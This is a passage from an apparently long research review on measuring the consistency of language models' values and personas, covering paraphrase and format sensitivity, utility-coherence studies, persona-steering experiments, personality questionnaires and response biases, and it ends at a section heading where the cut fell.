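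Both models still stayed in the same quadrant of the test, economically left and socially libertarian, under all ten wordings, and they contradicted themselves on only a minority of propositions. Röttger and colleagues also ran the models at temperature zero, so some of the contradictions may have come from small shifts between answers that were almost equally likely.

Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion a few months later. They found the distribution of answers closest on average to the model's distributions for all the versions, and used the average distance to it as the inconsistency score. A score of 0 means the model gives the same probabilities every time, and the maximum for a yes-or-no question is about 0.46. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent across paraphrases and across related questions on one topic. The chat version of Llama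 3 70B scored about 0.4 on questions about euthanasia and 0 on questions about women's rights. Its base version scored about 0.2 on euthanasia and 0.1 on women's rights.

Base models were generally more consistent, but this doesn't necessarily mean they have firmer values. A model that gave yes and no equal probability on every question would get a perfect consistency score of 0, so testers should always report the average answer alongside the score.

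More recent models seem to do better still. In Madur's comparison, five of them kept 90 to 100% of their verdicts after rewording, but the comparison used only ten pairs, all written by Madur, with three samples of each version. A model that would keep 80% of its verdicts across many pairs would still match on all ten about one time in nine. A single mismatch may also have nothing to do with wording, because repeating an identical prompt changed the verdict on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios in the full test. Estimating a 90% rate to within three percentage points would take almost 400 pairs.

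Models' answers to factual questions show similar instability. Lunardi and colleagues gave 34 models the original and five paraphrases of each question from six standard benchmarks, on subjects such as science and reading comprehension. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15 to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, even though it always gave its most likely answer to each wording. Many of the models were small or weak, and the best ones were much more consistent. But if rewording changes a model's answer about which gas plants absorb, a similar change in its answer about euthanasia may be weak evidence about its values. Any test of values should therefore include factual questions reworded in the same ways, to measure how unstable the model's answers are in general.

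### How often people change their answers

People are inconsistent too, and a simulated person could inherit this. Moore and colleagues gave 81 people all the paraphrases of a set of questions and another 84 people related questions on one topic. The large models were at least as consistent as the people. Across related questions, people had an average inconsistency of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3 and 0.12 for the base version. The people and the chat models were also less consistent on similar topics, such as euthanasia, and more consistent on others, such as women's rights.

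This comparison favours the models in one respect, because Moore and colleagues recorded a model's probabilities but a person's actual choices. A model that gives "yes" a 60% probability on every wording scores as perfectly consistent, while a person with the same 60% chance of saying yes would say yes to some wordings and no to others, and score as inconsistent. The comparison also favours people in another respect, because a person may remember their answer to one paraphrase and repeat it for the next, which a model that answers in separate calls cannot do. It would be fairer to sample a single answer from the model for each wording and to spread each person's questions over several weeks.

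Asking people in separate interviews would introduce another difference, because people sometimes really change their minds in between. A model's parameters stay the same between calls, so its inconsistency across calls cannot come from a change of mind. Human retest figures are more relevant to comparing successive versions of a chat product.

### Changing the format and the length

Changes of format often have larger effects than paraphrases. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions that pollsters had asked in 15 countries to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or had the models reply with a number instead of the option's text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

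That benchmark is lower than it may seem, because averaging removes most of the disagreement among a country's people, so country averages lie close together. On the four-point scale that Khan and colleagues used, one step is 0.33, so a shift of 0.114 amounts to just over a third of the answers moving one step in the same direction. A shift of that size is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to say which country a model resembles.

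Khan and colleagues also asked the models to compare 600 pairs of job applicants' cover letters, each pair rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had almost no effect when the letters differed in their attitude to hierarchy, but a very large one when they differed in long-term orientation. Ratings also changed when the model took the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues treat these changes of role as trivial, which is debatable because a coach and an employer may reasonably look for different things in a letter. Testers therefore need people to check changes of role as well as paraphrases.

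Response length is harder to study, because short and long answers may not measure the same thing. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In the short format, the model chose one of two actions, and Nair and Wang inferred from its choices how much weight it gave each of 301 values, such as honesty or privacy. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance, and values that tended to come up earlier got more weight. The two sets of weights correlated only weakly, although post-training improved the match.

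Part of the weak correlation could be due to chance. If repeated long answers correlate with each other at 0.5, say, and repeated short answers at 0.8, the two formats cannot correlate above about 0.63 (the square root of 0.5 × 0.8), even if the same values lie behind both. Nair and Wang compared repeated long answers, and they suggest that the poor agreement among OLMo 7B's may explain its weak match with the short format. The task also changed with the length. Someone who would tell a friend the truth out of honesty might still put the friend's feelings first when asked to list arguments. A cleaner test would ask for the same verdict in one word and at the end of a long answer. Madur came close to this by switching on each model's reasoning mode, which makes it work through a problem before answering. This changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model.

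### The dispute over coherent preferences

The strongest case for stable values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid impact, and made each model choose the one it preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per prompt. They then assigned each outcome x a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

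P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

fitted the choices as well as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap in utility into a probability.

The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, made up less than 1% of cases in the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities also correlated strongly across seven languages and across prompts with spelling errors, different phrasings or option labels.

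GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a finding that attracted particular attention. Khan and colleagues objected that the format had forced the model to rank nationalities. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

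The two groups disagree less about the data than their papers' titles suggest. Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options before they measure coherence. This is a sensible way to find an underlying preference, but it means that the low rate of cycles they report doesn't show that individual answers are stable. Utilities can also correlate highly across phrasings even when many pairs of outcomes switch order. Suppose that two phrasings give utilities that correlate at 0.95. If the underlying utilities of two outcomes differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, random error will put them in the wrong order under about 27% of phrasings. A model can thus reliably prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact even if its ranking of outcomes with similar utilities depends on the wording.

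Mazeika and colleagues interpret the remaining order effects as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A in both orders, but it consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They also show that averaging the two orders makes the utilities fit better. A slight, constant bias towards the letter A would produce the same choices and the same improvement. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter, since either way the model has no clear preference between the car and $3,000.

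The more important question is whether GPT-4o's neutral answers express a real commitment to valuing lives equally or a trained habit of avoiding the subject. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any preference between nationalities when asked outright, and they regard the forced choices as more revealing. Röttger and colleagues had earlier argued the opposite, that a position a model takes only under pressure is poor evidence about the model. When not told to choose, most of the GPT models they tested never picked any of the four options on the political questionnaire. GPT-4 rarely did so even when the prompt claimed that the user would lose his job and his grandmother would die.

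If we treat the Assistant as a character, Röttger and colleagues seem to be right about it. If it reliably declines to rank nationalities when it can, declining is part of its character, and the forced ranking describes what the network produces when the format rules out that answer. The ranking could still influence other decisions, and a tester would have to observe the model's conduct to find out. Some evidence suggests that forced choices carry over to freer settings. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

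Coherent preferences would not show that there is only one character, either. If 70% of calls go to a character who ranks x above y above z, and 30% go to one with the reverse ranking, the majority choices contain no cycles. But if the tester takes a single answer for each of the three pairs, the same mixture produces a cycle 21% of the time, so cycles in single answers are the better test.

### When the network may be rendering a firm character badly

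Marks and colleagues defend the character picture by arguing that the Assistant may be well defined even though the network sometimes portrays it wrongly. This defence applies to many of these results. For example, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" The model concluded in its reasoning that the sum was correct, but began its reply by calling it incorrect, then corrected itself and apologised.

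They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. They think the network has learned two conflicting things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it says "no" to such questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. They compare the network to an actor who cannot give a convincing performance because his directions are inconsistent.

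Marks and colleagues also consider a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right figure, or may have used the number as a coded message to the reader that has nothing to do with the character. Marks and colleagues count only the coded message as evidence against the persona selection model, and they think chatbots' strange mistakes usually have one of the other two explanations.

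The arithmetic case is easier than most because we know what the Assistant should have said. Nobody knows in advance what it thinks about euthanasia, so a tester has to infer the intended answer from the Assistant's answers before calling any of them errors.

This can work if different wordings push the answer in different directions, because the errors then largely cancel out, as in the earlier calculation with nine wordings. If errors come from the network's limitations, they should also become rarer as models improve. Some evidence supports this. Accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79 among the larger models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, and Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in more capable models. But a model with separate traits and no characters could become steadier in the same way, so the trend does not show that a model has a firm character despite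 its errors.

The defence fails when the wordings share a bias. If each wording's error has an independent part with variance v and a shared part with variance u, the average over m wordings has an error variance of u + v/m, and adding wordings reduces only v/m. The arithmetic bias towards "no" could persist across any number of yes-or-no paraphrases, but asking "What is 3 + 5?" would reveal it.

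A tester can apply the same idea to values by averaging over many wordings separately within each format. If yes-or-no questions, ratings and free text all lead to the same position, the tester can reasonably treat the scattered exceptions as errors. If each format produces a different position, as the results of Khan and colleagues suggest can happen, the answers alone don't show which position belongs to the character. Claiming that one format reveals the real Assistant and the others distort it would require independent evidence. A character that changes with context would also produce this pattern.

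If a model reverses its answers about well-known facts as often as its moral verdicts, the simplest explanation is a general fault in the network. If only the moral verdicts change, and mostly on topics that divide people, the Assistant may be undecided, which corresponds to the case where the author meant the character to be wrong. An undecided Assistant should also admit its uncertainty when asked, and should not become firm as the network improves.

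### Giving the model a character and changing the task

The tests so far require the tester to guess the character's values. A tester can also assign a character in the prompt and check whether it persists when the task changes. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) told five models to be, for example, happy or sad, a nurse or an economist, or economically left or right. The models then filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and answered questions in short and longer chats. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which traits the free text expressed.

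Reusens and colleagues measured consistency using entropy, which is 0 if every response shows the same trait and 1 if the responses are spread evenly across the possible traits. For a trait with two values, a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47. Happy and sad characters were the most consistent, with average entropies of 0.00 to 0.26 depending on the model. Occupations ranged from 0.21 to 0.42, personalities from 0.25 to 0.42, and political characters from 0.36 to 0.70.

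The results for Qwen 2.5 32B suggest that a political character is clear in some tasks and absent from others, rather than wavering a little in all of them. The model's political entropy averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.46 between tasks, which is close to what we would see if 41% of tasks gave 1 and the rest gave 0. Reusens and colleagues also counted neutral responses as inconsistent. A right-wing character who is asked what music she likes may never mention politics, and this raises the entropy as much as a contradiction would. A tester should report neutral and contradictory responses separately, and choose tasks that give the assigned trait a chance to appear.

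Khan and colleagues had less success when they told models to answer as people from a given country. The answers were on average about six times as far from the human results as the human results for different countries were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to about two. These ratios overstate the failure, because a single real person would also be some distance from every national average, but they don't suggest that naming a country is enough to make a model answer like a typical inhabitant.

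Models could generally maintain an assigned character that was happy, sad or professional, but they had trouble staying antagonistic, careless or neurotic, and in some cases closed to new experience. Reusens and colleagues attribute much of this difficulty to a bias towards socially desirable answers, which they found in free text and earlier researchers had found in personality questionnaires. Because this bias pushes answers in one direction, the resulting errors do not cancel out over many tasks.

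## Checking for trait combinations that people do not show

A chatbot that was reliably both warm and contemptuous would pass any test of paraphrase consistency, because it would give the same answers however the questions were worded. But those traits don't belong together, so the chatbot would count against the separable-character picture, which predicts that models will rarely combine traits that no character in the training text combines. Testing this prediction requires a way to decide which combinations are implausible.

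### Deciding that a combination is implausible

One approach is to check how rare the combination is among people. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, used surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely, or P(b | a) < P(b). For example, being a liberal makes an American less likely to support higher military spending. This test is better than counting the people who have both traits, because two unrelated rare traits, such as red hair and a passion for beekeeping, also seldom occur together. But it can label ordinary people incongruous. If 60% of the public and 50% of liberals support a policy, a liberal who supports it counts as incongruous, even though half of liberals do. Liu and colleagues therefore chose the opinions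 on which groups differed most.

A rare combination of traits is weak evidence that a model's character is incoherent, because most people are unusual in some way. Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. Rarity becomes even weaker evidence as a tester records more traits. A person with ten independent traits, each with a 10% chance of being unusual, has a 65% chance of being unusual in at least one. Thirty independent yes-or-no traits allow more than a billion combinations, so a long profile of almost any real person is unique. A tester who records dozens of the Assistant's traits will almost always find that no human respondent matches them all, so it is better to name a few suspicious pairs of traits in advance.

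A logical conflict between traits is stronger evidence that people do not combine them, but it is hard to distinguish from an unusual combination. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 random profiles from 26 attributes and discarded 856 that were incomplete or inconsistent, such as one for a five-year-old accountant. They kept profiles of unusual but possible people, including neurotic, disagreeable accountants. One of the models they tested, HER-32B, refused to play such an accountant because emotional volatility might not suit a stable accounting career. Xiao and colleagues call this a stereotype, and they are right about the temperament. But the model also cited the accountant's lack of education, which is closer to a real conflict, and the human annotators had kept that profile. Even a real contradiction between beliefs proves little, since many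 people believe things that cannot all be true.

A tester can also write short profiles based on the model's behaviour, mix them with profiles of real people and fictional characters, and ask readers which ones could describe a single individual. The real people provide a baseline, because readers will reject some of them too. If readers reject 20% of the real people and 25% of the model's profiles, the difference is little evidence that the model's traits are incoherent. Readers' stereotypes can affect their judgments, and readers can also invent explanations for odd combinations (a speaker who is both warm and contemptuous might be a snob who is kind to his friends). Samples of behaviour leave less room for such explanations than a list of adjectives does.

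All these methods compare the model with people, but the Assistant need not resemble a person. No survey respondent is endlessly patient, competent in law and medicine in dozens of languages, and without a body. Science fiction and web pages about chatbots describe many such characters, so the comparison profiles should include fictional AI systems. A trait that follows from the Assistant's job, such as never starting a conversation, shouldn't count as a sign of incoherence.

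### What personality questionnaires find in the default Assistant

Most studies of the Assistant's traits use the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe human personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Respondents rate statements about themselves from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements are reverse-worded, such as "I am introverted" for extraversion, so the scorer replaces a rating s with 6 − s. A consistent person gets about the same extraversion score from both kinds of statement.

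Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ran this check on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. For each model, they subtracted the average score on reverse-worded statements from the average score on the others. Among about a million people who had responded to the same 50 statements online, the average difference was close to 0. A program that always agreed strongly would get 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got about 1.5, far more than almost any person. GPT-4 got 0.6, which is higher than the scores of 89% of people but not extraordinary.

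Sühr and colleagues also used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that explain the correlations among many answers. It assumes that X = λW + ε, where X is the list of answers, W the underlying traits, λ how strongly each answer depends on each trait (its loading), and ε everything else. If a Big Five questionnaire works, each statement loads strongly on its own trait and weakly on the other four, and reverse-worded statements load with the opposite sign. Human answers to the BFI-2, a 60-statement questionnaire, show this pattern. Sühr and colleagues collected 100 completed questionnaires from each model in each of three set-ups, two with short persona descriptions and one with a preset first answer, and did not find the pattern in any of them. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) reports a similar failure for OpenAI's models.

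These factor results are weaker evidence about the Assistant than they seem, because factor analysis describes how respondents differ from one another, and the default Assistant is closer to a single respondent. When Sühr and colleagues gave the models no persona and no preset answer, the answers varied too little to analyse. The failure to find the five factors therefore applies to the many characters that the models played on request. A perfectly coherent person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might not produce five factors either, since her small day-to-day changes need not follow the same pattern as the differences between people.

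In one experiment from *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) had people rate a chatbot instead of asking it to describe itself. The 135 participants discussed three suspicious emails with the chatbot, which was based on GPT-4o-mini, then rated it on a 30-statement Big Five questionnaire. The factors in their ratings had no clear interpretation. The first mixed statements meant for extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness, and seven statements loaded on no factor. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely ratings of the statements for one trait correlate, ranged from 0.25 for extraversion to 0.53 for openness. Dregger and colleagues treat 0.5 as the lowest acceptable value.

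Even a chatbot with a perfectly coherent personality might have scored badly here. All the participants watched the chatbot do the same narrow task, and its four versions differed only in how artificial they were supposed to seem. Alpha tends to be low when the things being rated hardly differ in the trait, and nothing in the experiment made one version much more extraverted than another. The sample was also small for a factor analysis, as Dregger and colleagues acknowledge. A good control would be a human helper who follows the same script and is rated by as many people.

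### A habit of agreeing, or the wrong questions

A model that calls itself both introverted and extraverted may simply agree with whatever it reads. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) tests this explanation on 56 models by scoring ordinary and reverse-worded statements separately. If T is the trait and a habit of agreeing adds b to every rating, ordinary statements give T + b, and reverse-worded ones give T − b because their ratings are flipped. The average of the two scores is T, and half their difference is b. For example, a model that rates both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" 4 out of 5 gets scores of 4 and 2, so T is 3 and b is 1.

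The paper concludes that response bias explains most of the models' apparent personalities, and argues that trouble with the word "not" does not cause this bias. Only one of the 30 statements in one questionnaire contains an explicit negation, and removing the negated statements from another questionnaire hardly changed the results.

Language models can be biased towards either "yes" or "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put 37,975 variations of yes-or-no questions to several models, and in English they leaned towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". A tester therefore can't rely on an estimate of this bias from another task. The test should also include pairs of opposite statements unrelated to personality, rated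 on the same scale, to show how often the model agrees with both.

The bias towards socially desirable answers can make a model seem to have a coherent trait that it may lack, because it leads the model to agree that it is kind and deny that it is rude, as a kind character would. Response biases can therefore explain consistent answers about agreeableness as well as contradictory answers about extraversion, so both are weak evidence about whether a model has the trait. Opposites that are equally flattering, such as "I am spontaneous" and "I plan carefully", make a better test.

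Agreeing with both statements could also be in character for a familiar type of person, one who is eager to please. The tester can check this by disagreeing with the model in ordinary conversation, where there are no rating scales, because such a character should give way there too.

The other reply is that the questionnaire doesn't suit the model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that a poor factor structure may reflect a mismatched method rather than a missing trait. It cites a study that scored the values in models' free text and largely recovered the arrangement of values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz had found in people. Extraversion is a good example of a mismatch. Dregger and colleagues couldn't recover it as a separate dimension even with statements they had written for machines. They point out that chatbots rarely start conversations and that users don't want them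 to be assertive.

However, better statements may not be enough to produce the five factors. Dregger and colleagues cite Zierahn and colleagues (2026), who found that questionnaires adapted for language models didn't produce them even though the statements were suitable. The Assistant's traits may be organised differently from a human population's, but that would not make them incoherent. Questionnaires designed for models might settle this, but the human questionnaires give little reason to think that the Assistant combines traits no character would have.

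### Asking for unusual people

Testers have more control when they assign the combination themselves. Liu and colleagues prompted seven models, GPT-3.5 and six based on Llama 2, to write statements as a person with a given opinion, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. The 60 opinions concerned politics, race and gender. They then used GPT-4 to classify which of two opposing opinions each statement supported. The table shows the average share of statements that supported the assigned opinion.

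| Subject of the opinion | No group named | Group that tends to hold the opinion | Group that tends not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The success rate fell by 6 to 16 points when the prompt named a group that usually doesn't hold the opinion, and barely changed when it named one that usually does. The prompt stated the opinion, so sensible guessing from incomplete information doesn't explain the drop. Someone who knows that most liberals oppose higher military spending can still write as a liberal who supports it.

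Still, the models wrote what they were asked to at least about three quarters of the time, even for the unusual people, and GPT-3.5 showed no gap on gender. If a model could only play characters from its training text, and those characters were all stereotypes, it should have failed much more often. The failures are also hard to interpret because GPT-4 had to classify each statement as one of two opinions. A statement by a typical liberal and a muddled statement that leaned slightly the wrong way would both count as failures.

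In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (November 2026), Chu, Pong and colleagues tried to remove this weakness through training. One of their examples is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because she worries about grid stability. Their method, QuirkyMind, combines the text of a person's backstory with a numerical summary of it, then trains small additions to the model over several turns of dialogue so that its internal state moves towards the person's real answers and away from the other options. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy in predicting survey answers rose from 27–29% to 38–41%.

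The models were still wrong more often than right. The averages combine typical and unusual answers, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the unusual ones. On political questions, all three models started at exactly 13.8%. Different models rarely tie like that unless they all give the same stock answer, so part of the gain probably came from getting them to use the backstory at all.

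### Whether attributes add up

If traits vary separately, the simplest expectation is that their effects add. *As X, Do Y* (2026) shows how to test this inside a model. The tester records the internal activity for a neutral prompt, a prompt with X, a prompt with Y and a prompt with both. If Δ is the change from the neutral prompt, the interaction is

Δ(X and Y) − Δ(X) − Δ(Y),

which is zero when effects add. In that paper X is a persona and Y is a task, and they combined roughly additively at some points in the network. But inserting the sum into a run without the persona text did not reproduce the persona's longer answers.

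Two attributes of one persona seem to combine less simply. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) described personas by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time, and measured how far apart the personas were in the model's internal activity. In the chat version of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.4 with two attributes to 5.9 with five.

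Additive effects could not produce this drop in distance. If every attribute shifted the activity by its own fixed amount, the average squared distance between personas would be roughly the sum of the attributes' separate contributions, and a new attribute could only increase it. Based on the reported means and standard deviations, it fell by about 80%. Even if the model averaged the attributes instead of adding them, going from two to five equally strong attributes would reduce the squared distance by only 60%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ruled out wording and length as explanations. Paraphrasing the personas left the distances almost unchanged, and lengthening the descriptions from 12 to about 2,000 tokens without new attributes did not reduce them.

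Combining education with gender kept the model's opinions relatively close to those of real people, while combining political identity with income tended to make the match worse. Bhattacharyya and colleagues searched for the best and worst combinations, so some of the difference is probably due to chance, and the comparison is worth repeating on new questions.

Non-additive effects can also come from a mixture of whole characters. In the earlier example of blunt A and tactful B, two attributes that each favour A by 9 to 1 would raise the yes rate to 82% and then 89%, as two yes answers did. If the attributes' effects on the log odds added up, the two together would give 95%. Log odds suit this test better than probabilities, which can't keep adding up past 100%. But a mixture doesn't obviously explain why richer personas become more alike. Perhaps a detailed, unusual profile fits no learned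 character well, and the model falls back on the Assistant. The chat models lost more of the distance between personas than their base versions did (59% against 35% for the large Qwen model), which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### A crowd of simulated people

If a model relies on stock characters, its personas should also form clusters of similar respondents. Xiao and colleagues gave their 1,144 remaining profiles to eight models, had each persona fill in a 44-statement Big Five questionnaire, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans. They measured clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for respondents scattered at random and approaches 1 for tight clusters. The people scored 0.57, and seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.91.

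The profiles may explain much of this. Each one set every Big Five trait to low, neutral or high, which allows 243 combinations, so even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would tend to form clusters. The answers of the seven clustered models also varied locally in only about five to seven independent directions, compared with 14 for the people, roughly as expected if a model derived all 44 answers from the five assigned levels. Xiao and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real participants, and its answers again fell into separate groups on a two-dimensional map. This is better evidence that the clustering comes from the model, although such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

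The models that followed their profiles most closely also exaggerated them. Big Five differences between groups of people usually have a Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups) of 0.1 to 0.5. For Qwen3-32B, the average d between personas assigned high and low levels of a trait was 13.7. Averages on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4, so the standard deviation within a typical group must have been below about 0.3, which means that personas assigned the same level of a trait gave almost identical answers. The model seems to have expressed the assigned trait but left out most of what would have made each person different.

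When the same personas rated 131 moral dilemmas, however, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's ratings. If the models played a stock liberal or a stock conservative whenever a profile mentioned politics, ideology should have explained more of the variance.

### Carrying a persona over to another prompt

A character should stay consistent when the prompt that describes it changes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that adding more than a thousand tokens of detail about the same attributes changed little. The three personas that matched human moral judgements best and the three that matched them worst stayed the same.

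In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found larger effects from changing the wording of a prompt. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as a person's tolerance for risk, and measured the shift in the log odds of choosing answer A over B. They did this in base models and in versions with further training. For each attribute, they then fitted a gain, the factor by which the further training had strengthened or weakened its effect.

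The gains differed between attributes. In the OLMo-3 model, training strengthened most effects but weakened the effect of gender. Knowing these differences helped predict answers to new questions, most clearly in OLMo-3. But after Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompt, the old gains predicted less well than newly fitted ones in all six model pairs they tested, even when they adjusted the old gains for overall strength. In three pairs, the old gains predicted less well than assuming the same gain for every attribute. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt, or the country it mentioned, often worsened the predictions less.

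The old and new gains had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because of their shared average. When Zhou and colleagues removed that average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. These results concern how strongly each attribute affects the answers, so a persona might stay recognisable under both wordings. But a tester who finds an odd balance of traits with one prompt should repeat the measurement with another before attributing that balance to the character.

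### Stereotypes and ready-made characters

A model that had only learned which traits tend to go together would still be pulled towards stereotypes, because the word "liberal" would raise the probability of every opinion common among liberals, including the one the prompt had ruled out. The pull therefore does not by itself show that a model has a stock of ready-made characters and picks the nearest one.

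The two explanations lead to different predictions about topics the prompt doesn't mention. Suppose a tester asks for a liberal who supports higher military spending, then asks about gun control and abortion in the same response. If the model has only a stock liberal and a stock conservative available, responses that keep the military opinion should turn conservative on the other topics too, and responses that drop it should be liberal throughout. If the model has learned correlations, the military opinion should shift related answers somewhat and leave most others unchanged. This test wouldn't separate the explanations if the stock also included hawkish liberals, and the training text certainly contains some. The tester could instead combine traits drawn at random from unrelated subjects. If the model plays hundreds of these combinations consistently, the stock would have to be so large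 that it no longer explains anything.

The existing results slightly support the explanation that models learn correlations between traits. The models that Liu and colleagues tested could usually portray the unusual combination. Their tendency towards the usual one was strongest in politics, where group and opinion are most closely linked, and weaker for race and gender. If models instead drew on a small stock of characters, they would be more likely to fail abruptly.

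The correlations do not accurately match those among people, though. Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked whether groups that disagree more in human data also differ more when a model plays them. Across three tasks, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. They had deliberately chosen groups that disagreed strongly, and leaving out milder disagreements tends to lower such a correlation. Even so, the results do not support the idea that models have learned how real groups differ.

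### When a story's character acts against type

A model might also produce an implausible character because it fails to notice a conflict. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychological research on reading. The stories in each pair differ only in a middle passage. In one version, for example, Mary is a vegetarian, and she later orders a cheeseburger. Fifteen pairs contain a conflict like this between a trait and an action, and ten contain one between an event and its setting, such as wearing old jeans in a formal restaurant.

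When the six models rated coherence from 1 to 7, most gave the coherent and incoherent versions of the stories similar scores. Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B distinguished them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity just after the conflicting sentence could tell the versions apart with 80 to 96% accuracy, though this fell to between 60 and 82% by the end of the story. Most of the models therefore made little use in their ratings of information that was present internally when the conflict occurred.

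De Langis and colleagues also report, on limited evidence, that the models were less sensitive to conflicts between trait and action than to conflicts between event and setting, which would suggest a weaker grasp of character. Part of the evidence is perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text lower probability. Perplexity rose by more points in the setting stories, but those sentences were less predictable to begin with. The conflict multiplied perplexity by about 1.5 to 2.2 in the trait stories and 1.5 to 2.1 in the setting stories, which is no real difference. The classifier found setting conflicts easier, but the two sets had only ten and fifteen pairs. Human readers spent about the same time on both kinds of sentence, but that comparison combines coherent and incoherent versions, so it doesn't show how strongly people react to either conflict.

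The probabilities matter more than the ratings for predicting whether a model will write such a character itself. Perplexity is an average per token, so small changes compound over a sentence. In Llama 3.1 70B, the conflict with a trait raised perplexity from 6.3 to 11.7, which makes a ten-token sentence about 500 times less likely. A model that rates the cheeseburger story as coherent is therefore still unlikely to have Mary order the cheeseburger. The poor ratings are a more immediate problem for testers who use a model to judge whether a character's traits fit together. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so a newer judge may do better, but testers should first try it on stories with known conflicts.

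## Comparing what a model says about itself with what it does

A model that tends to agree with statements or choose flattering answers can produce a consistent personality profile that has little to do with how it behaves. Observing its behaviour provides a second measurement that these biases don't distort in the same way. If one character underlies both, a model that calls itself cautious should also refuse doubtful requests more often. A questionnaire alone can't show whether it does, however consistent the answers are. A mismatch may come from the model, but it may also come from a poor choice of behaviour to test or from the way the tester collects the answers.

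### Matching a statement to a behaviour

A good self-report item describes behaviour that an observer could see. A tester can count how often a model does what "I add warnings that the user did not ask for" describes, whereas "I am considerate" could refer to dozens of behaviours. The test prompts should give the model an opportunity to show the behaviour without requiring it. A request for a pasta recipe, for example, can't test how a model handles doubtful requests. People who haven't seen the self-reports should rate the replies, and the tester should add a simple count, such as the number of refusals, wherever one makes sense.

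One prompt per trait is too few. Suppose that a trait correlates at 0.3 with behaviour on any single prompt, and that the prompts have nothing else in common. Average behaviour over ten prompts then correlates with the trait at about 0.7. A tester who used only one prompt could find a weak correlation even for a well-defined character.

Separate calls can also hide a link between self-descriptions and behaviour, for the same reason that they make a mixture look like a blend. A model that calls itself blunt in one call may answer tactfully in the next, even if each of its characters describes itself accurately. The tester should therefore collect some self-descriptions and the matching behaviour within single conversations. In half of these conversations, the behaviour should come first, since a model that has just called itself blunt may act bluntly only because that fits the earlier text.

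### Traits borrowed from human psychology

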